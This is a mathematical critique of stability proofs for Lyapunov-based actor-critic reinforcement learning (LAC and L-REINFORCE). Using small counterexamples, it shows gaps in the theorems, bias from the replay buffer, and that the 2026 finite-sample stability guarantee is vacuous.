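Even when P_t converges to q, the expected cost need not converge to the average cost under q. For example, suppose a state either doubles or jumps to zero at each step, each with probability 0.5. After t steps it is away from zero with probability at most 2⁻ᵗ, so from every start P_t converges to the distribution with all its probability on zero. The expected distance from zero after one step is 0.5 × 2|x| = |x|, which is also the cost as the 2020 paper defines it. With L = c = |x|, condition (1) holds with α1 = α2 = 1, and (2) becomes 0 ≤ 0, so it holds too. Yet the expected cost stays at |s₁|, while the average cost under q is zero. After ten steps, the state is 1,024 times its starting value with probability 1/1,024 and is zero otherwise.

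The proof rules out this example with an assumption that the theorem doesn't state. Han and colleagues move the limit outside the integral using the dominated convergence theorem, which requires a single integrable function that is at least as large as every function in the sequence. To get one, they assume, in brackets, that the densities of P_t are bounded by a constant M for all states and times. Their dominating function is M α2 c(s), which must also have a finite integral over the state space. It doesn't when c(s) is the distance from zero and the state space is the whole line.

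Bounded densities conflict with what the theorem is meant to prove. On the line, the states within a distance ε of zero form an interval of length 2ε, which has probability at most 2εM if the density never exceeds M. For ε = 1/(4M), this is at most one half, so the expected distance from zero is at least 1/(8M) at every step and cannot tend to zero. If the halving rule starts with a uniform distribution between −1 and 1, the density near zero starts at 0.5 and doubles at each step, without limit. Similarly, in a bounded state space of higher dimension, a distribution with bounded density cannot concentrate on states that fill no volume. In all of LAC's tasks the zero-cost states fill no volume, since they require an exact speed, position or concentration.

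For this step to be sound, the cost must be bounded and continuous, and P_t must converge weakly to q, meaning that the average of every bounded continuous function under P_t converges to its average under q. Neither distribution needs a density. The expected cost then converges to E_q[c] by definition, and the argument is complete because E_q[c] is zero.

The clipped cost in the 2026 paper is bounded, as this requires. But it does not follow that the unclipped average E‖s_t‖² tends to zero, which is the conclusion of the paper's lemma. In the example where the state either doubles or jumps to zero, with probability 0.5 each, the expected clipped cost tends to zero, but the expected square doubles at every step because 0.5 × (2x)² = 2x².

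### Almost every start

The last part of the proof, which extends a result about random starts to each individual start, also has a gap, because a positive density at s₁ does not give s₁ a positive probability. For example, a rule could add 1 to every positive whole number and halve every other number. Halving such numbers never produces a positive whole number, so from a uniform start between −1 and 1 the state converges to zero with probability one. The only stationary distribution puts all its probability on zero. But the start s₁ = 1 leads to 2, 3, 4 and so on, and the definition of stability in mean cost includes this start if b = 1.

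Under the usual meaning of ergodicity, P_t converges to the same q from every individual start, so this exception cannot occur. If the cost is also bounded and continuous, Assumption 1 is unnecessary because the expected cost has the same limit from every start. If P_t converges only when the start is drawn from ρ, as in the 2026 wording, Assumption 1 is needed but is too weak. The argument also does not cover starts from which the expected cost oscillates without approaching a limit.

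A damped pendulum is a physical example. It eventually hangs straight down from almost every start, but it stays upright if it starts exactly balanced. This exception matters for a theorem about "any initial condition", though it may not matter in practice because the slightest disturbance would topple the pendulum.

### Noise and exploration

Condition (2) fails if something keeps disturbing the system at its target. Suppose the halving rule has added noise with mean zero and variance 1. The long-run variance V of the state then satisfies V = 0.25V + 1, so V = 4/3. With L = c = x², the expected change in L from x is 1 − 0.75x², and its long-run average is 1 − 0.75 × 4/3 = 0, as it must be. Condition (2) would require 0 ≤ −(4/3)α3, which is impossible for positive α3. The closed loop still satisfies Meyn and Tweedie's drift condition, so it is well behaved in their sense.

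The noise can come from the policy itself. Suppose the system is x' = x + a, where the action a has mean −0.5x and standard deviation 0.1. The closed loop then halves x at each step and adds noise of variance 0.01, so the long-run average of x² is 0.01/0.75, or about 0.013. This error is small, but it makes (2) false for every L and every α3.

LAC's entropy constraint (12) requires randomness of this kind. For a single Gaussian action, an entropy of at least −1 implies a standard deviation of at least 0.089. If (12) holds at the target, the policy keeps choosing random actions there, and any system that responds to those actions will move away. The exact versions of the two constraints are therefore incompatible for such a system. Applying the mean action after training removes the randomness, but this is a different policy with its own long-run distribution, for which (2) would need a separate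 argument.

### The case for a single inequality

Han and colleagues present replacing infinitely many inequalities with one as their main theoretical contribution. Berkenkamp and colleagues had checked the decrease on a grid of states using a learned model, but Han and colleagues point out that such grids become infeasible as the number of dimensions grows. Their own method needs no model and, unlike the earlier result for discounted control, no optimal policy.

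Osinenko, Yaremenko and Osokin (2021), in *A note on stabilizing reinforcement learning*, likewise observe that checking the decay over a region of states is not always feasible in applications such as robotics. In 2026 Han and colleagues also acknowledged, as a drawback of their approach, that estimating the distributions at all times would take a "tremendous, if not infinite" number of samples. The stationarity argument is separate from this sampling problem because it applies even with unlimited data.

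An earlier version of the theory did use a pointwise condition. The appendix of Tian's thesis reproduces it from a paper that Minghao Han, the first author of the LAC paper, submitted to the NeurIPS conference in 2019. Its Lemma 1 assumes (1) and

E[L(s') | s] − L(s) ≤ −α3 c(s) for every state s.

The proof adds up these inequalities along the trajectory and finds that the expected costs have a finite sum, so they tend to zero. The lemma even implies a rate, which the appendix does not mention. By (1), c(s) is at least L(s)/α2, so

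E[L(s') | s] ≤ (1 − α3/α2) L(s),

and the expected value of L shrinks by at least a fixed factor at each step. For the halving rule with L = c = x² and α3 = 0.75, the factor is 0.25, which is exact.

The appendix then drops the lemma because it requires one constraint per state. Its replacement, also called Theorem 1, averages the decrease over a sampled trajectory of N steps. The proof treats the trajectory's starting time as uniformly distributed and derives the inequality for every starting time. This does not follow, since an average can be negative while some of its terms are positive. If the inequality did hold for every stretch of N steps, adding it up over consecutive stretches would again bound the sum of all costs. The 2020 version avoids this error by averaging over all time, but as a result the starting value of L no longer provides a bound.

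Published criticism of the 2020 theorem is hard to find. Osinenko and colleagues examine a different actor-critic proof, by Vamvoudakis and colleagues, for systems in continuous time. That method adds a term to the control action to compensate for network errors, and the proof treats the term's effect on L as negative although it can have either sign. In the counterexample, the actor has learned the optimal policy perfectly. If the added term has a gain of 3, its constant A is 1 and the first state variable is zero, their formula shows that L rises when the second variable is between about −2.62 and −0.38. This refutes the proof, which relies on a false inequality, but it does not show that the system diverges. The 2020 theorem has a different problem, which is that its central inequality is equivalent to what the theorem is supposed to prove.

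### An inequality for every horizon

The telescoping sum proves more if the average stays finite. Suppose that L is never negative, that E[L(s₁)] is finite, and that for every horizon T = 1, 2, 3, …

(1/T) Σ E[L(s_{t+1}) − L(s_t) + α3 c(s_t)] ≤ 0, with t running from 1 to T.

Then the expected costs of all steps add up to at most E[L(s₁)]/α3, and E[c(s_t)] tends to zero. The proof takes three lines:

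1. Multiplying by T and cancelling the intermediate values of L gives E[L(s_{T+1})] − E[L(s₁)] + α3 Σ E[c(s_t)] ≤ 0.
2. Since E[L(s_{T+1})] is not negative, the sum of E[c(s_t)] up to T is at most E[L(s₁)]/α3.
3. This bound is the same for every T, so it also holds for the infinite sum, and the terms of a finite sum of non-negative numbers must tend to zero.

This is the 2019 lemma's argument under a weaker hypothesis, since the decrease no longer has to hold at each state. It needs no stationary distribution, no densities and neither bound in (1). L now matters because its starting value sets an upper limit on the total cost. For the halving rule with L = c = x², a start at 0.8 and α3 = 0.75, that upper limit is 0.64/0.75 (about 0.853), and the total cost equals it exactly.

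Unlike (2), the condition can fail for a system that converges. Under x' = x/(1 + x), a state that starts at 1 moves to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. If the cost is x, the total cost is infinite, so no L with a finite starting value satisfies the condition at every horizon. A suitable L does exist if the cost is x², because the total is then about 1.64.

There are again infinitely many inequalities, one for each horizon instead of one for each state. The inequality for a single horizon T shows that the average cost over the first T steps is at most E[L(s₁)]/(α3 T), but it does not bound the cost of later steps. Letting T go to infinity leaves the single inequality (2), but the term E[L(s₁)]/T vanishes in the limit.

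Even the condition for every horizon does not imply stability in Lyapunov's sense. The doubling system satisfies it. Let the start be uniform between −1 and 1, with c = |x| and α3 = 1, and let L be 5|x| when |x| is below 1 and |x| otherwise, so that (1) also holds, with α1 = 1 and α2 = 5. The change in L plus the cost is then

- 10|x| − 5|x| + |x| = 6|x| when |x| is below 0.5,
- 2|x| − 5|x| + |x| = −2|x| when |x| is between 0.5 and 1,
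- 0 − |x| + |x| = 0 when |x| is 1 or more.

Under the uniform start, the first range contributes 0.75 to the average and the second contributes −0.75. After one step, the states that began within 0.5 of zero are again uniform between −1 and 1, and all others contribute nothing from then on. The average is therefore zero at every step, and the condition holds at every horizon. But L rises from every nonzero state within 0.5 of the target, and the target is unstable.

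The total cost here, averaged over starts, is at most 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. The average cost at any single step is therefore also at most 2.5, but the bound does not guarantee that trajectories starting near the target stay near it. It also does not give a rate at which the cost falls. At least one of the first 100 steps must have an expected cost of 0.025 or less, but the bound does not determine which. The closer a start is to zero, the later its cost peaks.

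The bound is even weaker for individual starts. At most a tenth of the starts, weighted by ρ, can have an expected total cost above ten times the bound, but nothing identifies them in advance. A set of starts with probability zero can have an infinite total cost, as with the start at 1 in the whole-number example. A controller that must work from every state in a region needs a condition that holds at each of them.

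## What the sampled constraint measures during training

Han and colleagues treat constraint (11) as a version of condition (2) that an algorithm can evaluate on samples. But (11) replaces the long-run distribution μ with the replay buffer, the current policy's action at s with the recorded one, and L with a trained network. Han and colleagues do not derive how these replacements affect the inequality, but their equations are enough to do so.

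### Old transitions and old actions

An estimate is unbiased if its average over many samples equals the quantity it estimates. Han and colleagues call (11) an unbiased estimate of (2) and say that using the recorded action may increase its variance. (11) is unbiased if the states in the buffer follow μ and the current policy chose every recorded action. In that case, L_c(s, a) averages to L(s), the next state s' has its closed-loop distribution, and L_c(s', a_θ(s', ε)) averages to L(s').

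A replay buffer meets neither requirement. In the released code, training on the gene network CompGRN runs for 100,000 steps, or 250 episodes of 400 steps. If the buffer keeps every transition, the newest episode supplies only 0.4% of them by the end of training, about one in a batch of 256, and the rest come from earlier policies.

Constraint (11) evaluates the current policy only at s', so it doesn't test the policy at states that occur only at the start of episodes. For example, suppose the system is x' = x + a, every episode starts at 1, and an older policy halved the state at each step. The buffer then holds the transitions 1 → 0.5, 0.5 → 0.25 and so on. The current policy also halves states up to 0.5 but doubles larger ones. Let the critic be the one-step cost, L_c(x, a) = c = (x + a)², which is exact for every policy. With α3 = 0.5, the first transition contributes 0.0625 − 0.25 +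 0.125 = −0.0625 to the constraint, and all later ones are negative too. The buffer therefore satisfies (11), but under the current policy every new episode runs 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

LAC keeps adding new episodes. In this example, the first doubling step would contribute +14, so the fault would soon show up. A smaller fault would take longer to outweigh the old data.

The way episodes end also distorts the average. A CartPole episode stops when the pole falls, and Staa found that the GRN code stops an episode when the cost exceeds 100, a rule the paper doesn't mention. Failed episodes are therefore short and supply few transitions. If half of all CartPole episodes fail after 15 steps and the others last the full 250, the failed episodes supply less than 6% of the transitions in the buffer. In Staa's version of the two tasks, a failure has a cost of 100, which partly offsets the small number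 of transitions from failed episodes.

Old policies also affect the critic when its target is the sum of costs over N steps. A model-free algorithm can take those costs only from the recorded episode, where an older policy chose the later actions. With N = 5, the critic therefore predicts the cost of one action followed by five steps of old behaviour. The discounted target avoids this problem if it uses the current policy's action at s'.

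### What remains of an episode after averaging

Consider first a single episode of T steps in which one policy chose every action. The changes in L telescope, as in the proof of the theorem, and their average is

(L(s_{T+1}) − L(s₁))/T.

If L falls from 100 to 20 in 250 steps, the average change is −80/250 = −0.32 per step, whether L fell steadily or climbed to 1,000 in between. If the same fall takes 25,000 steps, the average change is −0.0032 per step.

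The cost term in (11) puts some limit on such excursions, because the constraint requires the costs over this episode to add up to at most 80/α3, which is 80 for α3 = 1 and 800 for α3 = 0.1. An excursion with a high L but a low cost adds little to this total, so the theorem needs a bound relating L to the cost.

The allowance does not grow with episode length. Suppose a controller lowers L by 80 early in the episode and then keeps a small error with a cost of 0.01 per step. Ignoring the early costs, it satisfies the constraint with α3 = 1 for episodes of up to 8,000 steps and violates it for longer ones. The result therefore depends on when the experimenter ends the episode. This does not happen with condition (2), because the long-run average change in L is exactly zero.

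In a replay buffer, the telescoping leaves an additional term. Let a_t be the recorded action at step t and b_t the action that the current policy would take at the same state. Adding up the changes in (11) over a recorded episode gives

L_c(s_{T+1}, b_{T+1}) − L_c(s₁, a₁) + Σ [L_c(s_t, b_t) − L_c(s_t, a_t)], with t running from 2 to T.

The sum compares the current policy's action with the recorded one at each state. After division by the episode length T, the end values contribute less as episodes get longer, but the comparison remains. The constraint therefore partly measures how much the current policy improves on earlier policies.

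A policy can pass this comparison without ever settling. In another made-up system, the action alone decides the cost of each step. Older policies paid 10 per step, and the current one pays 5 per step forever. With γ = 0.995, an endless cost of 5 has a discounted total of 5/0.005 = 1,000. An exact critic gives 1,000 for the current policy's action and 1,005 for a recorded one, which costs 10 once before the current policy takes over. With α3 = 0.1, every old transition contributes

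1,000 − 1,005 + 0.1 × 10 = −4.

A transition made by the current policy contributes 1,000 − 1,000 + 0.5 = +0.5, which is correctly positive because the cost is not falling. But the average over the buffer stays negative until less than a ninth of its transitions are old.

### How strict α3 is when the critic is exact

Write L_next for the expected value of L_c(s', a_θ(s', ε)). An exact discounted critic satisfies L_c(s, a) = c + γL_next, so the bracket in (11) becomes

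L_next − (c + γL_next) + α3 c = (1 − γ)L_next − (1 − α3)c.

The first term on the right is a weighted average of the costs that the current policy will incur from the next step onwards, with weights (1 − γ)γᵏ. With γ = 0.995, half the weight falls on the first 138 steps. Constraint (11) requires this average to be at most (1 − α3) times the average recorded cost, so with α3 = 0.1 it must be at least 10% lower.

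With α3 = 1, the value used in the paper, the second term disappears and the left side of (11) is (1 − γ) times the average of L_next. This cannot be negative, and it is zero only if the policy removes all cost within one step from practically every state in the buffer.

The N-step target leads to a similar result. If L_c(s_t, a_t) is the expected sum of c_t, …, c_{t+N} under the current policy, the next value is the sum of c_{t+1}, …, c_{t+N+1}. All terms but two cancel, and the bracket becomes

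E[c_{t+N+1}] − (1 − α3)c_t.

With α3 = 1, this is the expected cost N + 1 steps ahead, or six steps ahead for N = 5. This cost again cannot be negative.

With an exact critic and α3 = 1.0, λ could therefore never fall, but Han and colleagues report that it reached zero in every training run. The algebra alone supports Staa's suspicion of a misprint. In Staa's FetchReach runs, λ did settle with α3 = 1.0, but only an inexact critic, such as one fitted to old policies' costs, could have let it fall there.

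The horizon also affects how strict the constraint is. With α3 = 0.1 and N = 5, the cost has to fall by 10% within six steps, about 1.7% per step if it falls at a constant rate. With N = 2, the horizon in the released code, it has to fall by 10% within three steps, or about 3.5% per step. This fits Staa's finding that λ did not fully converge with the shorter horizon.

### A scalar example and the discount

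The rule x' = ax with cost c = x² shows how α3 depends on the speed of the closed loop. The discounted cost-to-go is

L(x) = x² + γa²x² + γ²a⁴x² + … = x²/(1 − γa²),

as long as γa² is below 1. The left side of the decrease condition is then

L(ax) − L(x) + α3 x² = x²[α3 − (1 − a²)/(1 − γa²)],

so the largest admissible α3 is (1 − a²)/(1 − γa²). For the sum with N = 5 it is 1 − a¹². Every term is proportional to x², so it makes no difference which states the buffer contains.

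| a | Behaviour | Largest α3, discounted critic (γ = 0.995) | Largest α3, sum with N = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | converges | 0.979 | 0.718 |
| 0.99 | converges | 0.802 | 0.114 |
| 0.999 | converges slowly | 0.286 | 0.012 |
| 1.001 | diverges | none | none |

No convergent system in the table satisfies the constraint with α3 = 1, and the slowest violates it with α3 = 0.1 if the critic uses the short sum. So a violated constraint is not evidence that the closed loop is unstable.

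At a = 1.001 the state diverges, as in the earlier example of x' = 1.1x, but the discounted cost-to-go is finite, at about 332x². *Wasserstein Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized Linear-Quadratic Control* (2026) gives a general condition for linear systems with quadratic costs. Under its assumptions, the discounted cost is finite exactly when all eigenvalues of √γ times the closed-loop matrix are inside the unit circle. In the scalar case, this allows any a below 1/√γ, or about 1.0025 for γ = 0.995.

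The decrease condition rejects a = 1.001, because L rises from every nonzero state. But L rises by only 0.2% per step, and a trained critic would have to be accurate enough to detect that. The state grows by 28% over a 250-step episode, which is easy to overlook when the starting states are random.

With discounting, the optimal controller can also fail to stabilise the system. For example, the system x' = 1.1x + a with cost x² + 1000a² penalises actions heavily. With γ = 0.8, the controller that minimises the discounted cost is about a = −0.018x. The state still grows by 8% per step under this controller, because later costs count too little to justify a stronger response. The optimal controller stabilises this system only if γ is above about 0.90, and with γ = 1 it shrinks the state by 9.5% per step.

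This is why the earlier stability result by Postoyan and others (2017), for discounted control of deterministic nonlinear systems, requires a discount factor close enough to 1. *Stability analysis of optimal control problems with time-dependent costs* (2022) extends such results to costs that change over time. For linear systems, de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025), in *Discounted LQR*, show that existing stability conditions based on the optimal cost-to-go are conservative, derive sharper ones, and give methods for finding a nearly optimal controller that stabilises the system.

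The conclusion is weaker when there is noise. *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues, 2025) proves recurrence, which roughly means that the state keeps returning to a neighbourhood of the target, with the discount as the adjustable parameter. None of these results transfers directly to LAC, because its actor is not guaranteed to be near an optimum, though its γ of 0.995 may well be close enough to 1 for its tasks.

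### The printed maximum and errors in the critic

The algebra above assumes that the critic's target uses the current policy's next action. Equation (8), as printed, uses the most expensive one. If M is the critic's highest value for any action at s', the bracket in (11) becomes

(1 − γ)L_next − γ(M − L_next) − (1 − α3)c.

The new middle term is never positive, so the bracket can be negative even with α3 = 1. If the policy's action has a value of 2 and the worst action has a value of 10, as in the earlier illustration of (8), the bracket is 0.01 − 7.96 = −7.95.

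The maximum makes the test easier to pass, but some policies still fail it. Suppose the action in the scalar example sets the factor to any value from 0 to 1. For a policy that always picks 0.9, the largest admissible α3 rises from 0.979 to 30.8. A policy that always picks 1 leaves the state unchanged and still fails for every positive α3.

With the literal maximum, λ could therefore fall to zero at α3 = 1.0. Staa's list of differences between the code and the paper does not mention the maximum, so it does not show which target the published runs used. *Battery Model Calibration with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Unagar, Tian and colleagues, 2020), which applies LAC to estimate how far a battery has aged, prints the same maximum. The value of 0.1 in the code is still the simpler explanation, because it needs no search for the worst action.

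Even without the maximum, small errors in the critic can change the sign of (11). If L_c(s, a) exceeds c + γL_next by e, the bracket is e lower than it would be if the two were equal. With α3 = 1 and γ = 0.995, the bracket turns negative once e exceeds 0.5% of L_next.

Errors in this direction are likely while training is going well. The target network lags the critic by roughly 200 updates, so while costs are falling it holds older, higher values. If the values fall by 1% over 200 updates, the critic learns from targets that are about 1% too high, and e is about twice the 0.5% margin. The sampled constraint then holds because the policy has recently improved, whether or not L falls along the policy's trajectories.

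The actor introduces another error because it looks for actions with low estimated cost, and so tends to find those that the critic underestimates. Suppose two actions both have a true value of 10, and the critic's estimate of each is off by +1 or −1 at random. The lower of the two estimates averages 9.5. With the N-step target, the critic's value at s comes from a fit to recorded costs and doesn't have this error, so the constraint shows a false decrease of 0.5 on average. Staa suggests adding a second critic to LAC to counter such underestimates, and implemented one, but left it out of the study.

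### The bounds on L

Condition (1) requires α1 c ≤ L ≤ α2 c at every state. LAC writes L_c as a sum of squares, which only keeps it from being negative, and training neither enforces nor checks either bound.

An exact discounted critic satisfies the lower bound with α1 = 1 because the sum includes the present cost, but a trained network may not satisfy it. If the network outputs zero at a state far from the target, a transition into that state counts as a large decrease. Transitions out of the state would count as violations, because the positive cost there requires L to decrease and L cannot fall below zero, but the buffer may contain few such transitions.

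Exploration noise can make the upper bound fail even for a perfect critic, as the CartPole cost does. Under the earlier policy for x' = x + a, whose action has mean −0.5x and standard deviation 0.1, the discounted cost-to-go from the target is about 2.65 for γ = 0.995, although the cost x² there is zero. From x = 1 the cost-to-go is about 3.98. Exploration noise contributes two thirds of that, and would contribute the same amount from any starting state.

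Fitting the critic by regression makes the problem near the target worse, because the LAC loss measures the critic's absolute error while the upper bound limits the ratio of L to c. In the noise-free example with a = 0.9, the exact value at x = 0.01 is about 0.0005. A critic that outputs 0.01 there is off by about 0.0095. This adds no more to the loss than the same error on a value of 100, but it makes the ratio of L to c 100 instead of about 5. If the critic still outputs 0.01 at x = 0.001, the ratio is 10,000.

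Without an upper bound on L, L can be large even when the starting state is close to the target. The 2019 lemma also no longer gives a convergence rate, because its factor 1 − α3/α2 approaches 1 as α2 grows.

### What a multiplier of zero shows

In their appendix, Han and colleagues write that the fall of λ to zero "implies that the stability guarantee is valid".

The multiplier λ is a running total of g scaled by the learning rate, where g is the batch average of the bracket in (11). With the paper's learning rate of 0.0003, λ needs about 33,000 updates to fall from 1 to 0 if g averages −0.1. A λ of zero therefore shows that g has recently been negative on average.

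A negative batch mean g does not show that the bracket was negative at most states, let alone all. In a batch of 256, suppose the bracket is −1 for 200 transitions and +3 for the other 56. Then g is −32/256 = −0.125 and λ falls, although more than a fifth of the transitions violate the condition.

A fall in λ does not show that (2) holds either. With α3 = 0.1, λ also falls under the policy whose cost stays at 5 per step forever, as long as enough old transitions with a cost of 10 remain.

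The batches used to update λ come from the same data that trains the critic and actor. The critic fits its values to the buffer, the actor lowers those values on the same transitions, and λ accumulates the resulting constraint values. A held-out test would freeze both networks, run new episodes under the frozen policy and evaluate the bracket on those episodes. LAC's training has no such step, so errors that the actor has learned to exploit can also push λ down. Later work has nevertheless treated the guarantee as established. Unagar and colleagues write that LAC "has been proved" to be able to learn policies with guaranteed stability, and their own experiments measure how accurately it recovers a battery's parameters.

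Staa treats λ as an indicator of how well the agent has learned a valid Lyapunov function, but also notes that a λ above zero does not in itself mean instability. The second claim is easier to defend because each α3 sets a different requirement. A good controller can leave λ high under a strict α3 while a worse one brings it to zero under a lenient α3, as in Staa's GRN runs.

When λ falls also depends on the optimiser settings. The released code uses a learning rate of 0.0001 for λ, while the paper gives 0.0003, although Staa found that this made no significant difference to performance. The code also reduces the learning rates of the actor and the critic during training but keeps the rate for λ constant, so λ can still be falling late in a run, when the policy hardly changes.

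Once λ is zero, only the entropy terms of (14) are left, and they push the policy towards more random actions whenever their own multiplier β is positive. The cost can then rise until the batches violate (11) again. If g jumps to 0.5, λ needs 67 updates to reach 0.01, where the cost gradient has 1% of the weight it has when λ is at its cap. The plots that Han and colleagues offer as validation therefore end in a phase when the actor's objective does not reward bringing the system closer to its target.

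## Stability probabilities from a finite number of trajectories

The 2020 theorem requires exact long-run averages, so Han and colleagues described its guarantee as asymptotic in the amount of data. Their 2026 paper replaces the exact averages with estimates from M trajectories of T steps each and gives a formula for the probability that the closed loop is stable. The current policy generates all the trajectories, which avoids the old transitions and actions of a replay buffer. The equations below follow the preprint. In the abstract of the final version, published in *Automatica*, Han and colleagues still say that this probability approaches 1 as the amount of data grows.

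### Two errors and a margin

The theorem concerns the quantity

Δ(s) = E[L(s') | s] − L(s) + α3 c(s),

whose average under the long-run distribution μ must be at most zero for condition (2) to hold. The cost is clipped at c̄ and L is at most α2 c, so Δ always lies between −α2 c̄ and (α2 + α3)c̄. The paper calls the largest possible size of Δ b₁ = (α2 + α3)c̄ and the width of its range b₂ = (2α2 + α3)c̄.

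A sample average of Δ can differ from the average under μ because the trajectories are short. The states in the first T steps follow the distributions P₁, …, P_T, which may still be far from μ. Han and colleagues assume that

Σ ‖μ − P_t‖₁ ≤ 2T^κ, with t running from 1 to T,

for some exponent κ between 0 and 1. (The paper writes γ for κ.) The distance ‖μ − P_t‖₁ is 0 if the two distributions agree and 2 if they do not overlap at all. Under this assumption, the error from finite T is at most 2b₁T^(κ−1), which shrinks as the trajectories get longer.

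The sample average can also be off because there are only M trajectories. The average of Δ along each trajectory lies in a range of width b₂. These M averages are independent, so by Hoeffding's inequality their mean falls more than β below its expected value with probability at most exp(−2Mβ²/b₂²).

Theorem 1 combines the two errors. Besides the bounds on L in condition (1), it requires

T ≥ (b₁/ε)^(1/(1−κ)),  (25)

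(1/(MT)) Σ Σ Δ(s_{t,m}) ≤ −ε,  (26)

where s_{t,m} is the state at step t of trajectory m and ε is a positive safety margin. The closed loop is then mean square stable with a probability of at least

1 − exp(−2M((ε − 2b₁T^(κ−1))/b₂)²).  (27)

The bracket in (27) is the part of the margin that remains after subtracting the error from finite T. It must be positive for Hoeffding's inequality to apply, but (25) does not ensure this. If T is at the limit in (25), the error from finite T can be 2ε, which makes the bracket −ε. Squaring removes the sign, so (27) gives the same probability as for infinitely long trajectories. Replacing b₁ by 2b₁ in (25) and requiring strict inequality would correct this.

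The assumption about κ is harder to repair. If the system is stable in the theorem's sense, μ puts all its probability on the target, and ‖μ − P_t‖₁ is twice the probability that the state is not exactly at the target at step t. The assumption then requires the system to spend, on average, at most T^κ of the first T steps away from the target. The halving rule with a random start between −1 and 1 spends all T steps away from the target, because halving a nonzero number never gives zero. It therefore violates the assumption at T = 2 for every κ below 1, even though it converges to the target, halving its distance at every step.

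### L-REINFORCE and the CartPole test

Han and colleagues derive a training algorithm from the same inequality. REINFORCE, one of the oldest policy-gradient methods, runs the policy, adds up the costs that follow each action, and makes actions with expensive consequences less likely. The new algorithm, L-REINFORCE, does the same for the average of Δ over a trajectory. Most of L cancels in this average, and the starting value L(s₁) does not depend on the policy. What remains for the action at step t is

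α3(c_{t+1} + … + c_T) + L(s_{T+1}).

L-REINFORCE is REINFORCE with an additional penalty on the final state. The paper's equation (38) omits α3, but the derivation after it keeps it. With α3 = 0.005, the value used in the experiment, the derivation gives one unit of L at the final state the same weight as 200 units of cost along the trajectory. Unlike in LAC, α3 affects the actor's gradient directly. Han and colleagues regard REINFORCE as the special case of L-REINFORCE in which L is the cost and α3 is 1.

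Each round collects M = 20 trajectories of T = 250 steps, updates the policy once, and then fits the network used to compute L towards a discounted cost-to-go. Training stops when the average of Δ is below −ε for some α3. Since α3 can be arbitrarily small, this only requires L to fall by more than εT over a trajectory on average. With ε = 0.0001, a fall of just over 0.025 in 250 steps is enough.

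The test task is a simulated CartPole in which the policy chooses among forces of −10, 0 and 10 newtons. The cart starts up to one metre from the centre, with the other three state variables within 0.05 of zero. The plotted L-REINFORCE trajectories settle from several starting states. Under REINFORCE, the cart does not settle at the centre and the pole keeps swinging.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Lyapunov condition, because REINFORCE was trained on the norm of the state, not on the clipped square, and without a penalty on the final state. A closer comparison would have used REINFORCE with the same cost and any reasonable estimate of the costs after the trajectory ends.

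The policy's randomness rules out the theorem's conclusion, as LAC's exploration noise does. The policy uses a softmax, which gives every option a positive probability, so it will eventually push with 10 newtons even when the pole is upright and the cart is at rest in the centre. Therefore, no policy that L-REINFORCE can train in this task is exactly mean square stable.

### Why the two conditions exclude each other

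The preprint does not compare (25) with (26), but a short calculation shows that they can never hold together. A model-free algorithm has only the recorded next state with which to estimate E[L(s') | s], so the changes in L telescope along each trajectory:

1. For one trajectory, the sum of Δ is L(s_{T+1}) − L(s₁) + α3 Σ c(s_t).
2. L and c are never negative, and L(s₁) is at most α2 c̄, so this sum is at least −α2 c̄. The same holds for its average over the M trajectories.
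3. Condition (26) requires that average to be at most −εT. Hence T ≤ α2 c̄/ε.

Let B = b₁/ε = (α2 + α3)c̄/ε. Then (25) becomes T ≥ B^(1/(1−κ)). B is larger than α2 c̄/ε because α3 is positive, and the exponent 1/(1−κ) is greater than 1.

- If B is at least 1, raising it to this exponent does not make it smaller. Then (25) requires T ≥ B, while (26) requires T ≤ α2 c̄/ε < B.
- If B is below 1, every trajectory satisfies (25). But α2 c̄/ε is then also below 1, so (26) requires T to be less than one step, which is impossible.

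No system, policy or function L can satisfy both conditions. Theorem 1 is therefore vacuously true and cannot be used to certify any controller.

The CartPole experiment used 250 steps, with c̄ = 1,000, α3 = 0.005 and ε = 0.0001. A constant σ = 0.01 in the formula for L makes α2 at least 0.01. With α2 = 0.01, (26) allows at most 10/0.0001 = 100,000 steps, while (25) requires at least 15/0.0001 = 150,000 even as κ approaches zero. This minimum rises to about 560,000 steps for κ = 0.1 and 22.5 billion for κ = 0.5.

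The actual starting states make (26) even harder to satisfy. Their squared distance from the target is at most 1.0075, far below c̄, so with α2 = 0.01, L starts at about 0.0101 at most. It therefore cannot fall by 0.0001 per step for more than 100 steps. For (26) to hold over 250 steps, α2 would have to be at least about 0.025, and (25) would then require 300,000 steps.

Changing the constants would not resolve the conflict. Because L cancels under μ, the average of Δ under μ is α3 times the average cost, which is never negative. A sample average of −ε or less is therefore wrong by at least ε. Condition (25) is supposed to make the trajectories long enough to keep the error from finite T within the margin, but (26) can hold only if the error is at least ε. If E[L(s') | s] were known exactly, the sum would telescope only on average, and (26) could hold by chance on long trajectories, but this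 would not be evidence of stability.

Waiving (25) would not save the guarantee either. Suppose the error from finite T were zero. By step 3, ε is at most α2 c̄/T, and b₂ is more than 2α2 c̄, so ε/b₂ is below 1/(2T) and the probability in (27) is below

1 − exp(−M/(2T²)).

For M = 20 and T = 250 this is 0.016%, whatever the other constants are. With the published ε and α2 = 0.01, (27) gives a probability of less than one in a billion, and raising it to 95% would require about 94 billion trajectories. Han and colleagues plot (27) for CartPole and report that it rises sharply once T satisfies (25), but (26) can no longer hold when trajectories are that long.

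Conditions (25) and (26) contradict each other, so no additional assumption can reconcile them. A correction would have to replace one of them with a different kind of condition. Gaps in the proofs of other data-driven stability theorems are sometimes easy to close. Berger and Wang (2022) reported in *Comments on "Data driven stability analysis of black-box switched linear systems"* that a theorem by Kenanian and colleagues relied on a result for convex optimisation although its own problem was not convex. The theorem's conclusions still held under one mild additional assumption.

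### What the probability refers to

A correct bound of this type would limit the probability that an unstable closed loop passes the test, for example to 5%. It would not give "the probability that the system is stable", because once the system and the policy are fixed, the closed loop either is stable or is not. Only the trajectories are random, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how often a set of them is misleading.

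Suppose a test passes every stable controller and 5% of unstable ones. If someone trains 100 controllers and only one is stable, about five of the 99 unstable controllers will also pass, so only about one in six of the controllers that pass is stable. Calculating the probability that a given controller is stable therefore also requires knowing how common stable controllers were before the test, which can't be determined from the trajectories of one controller.

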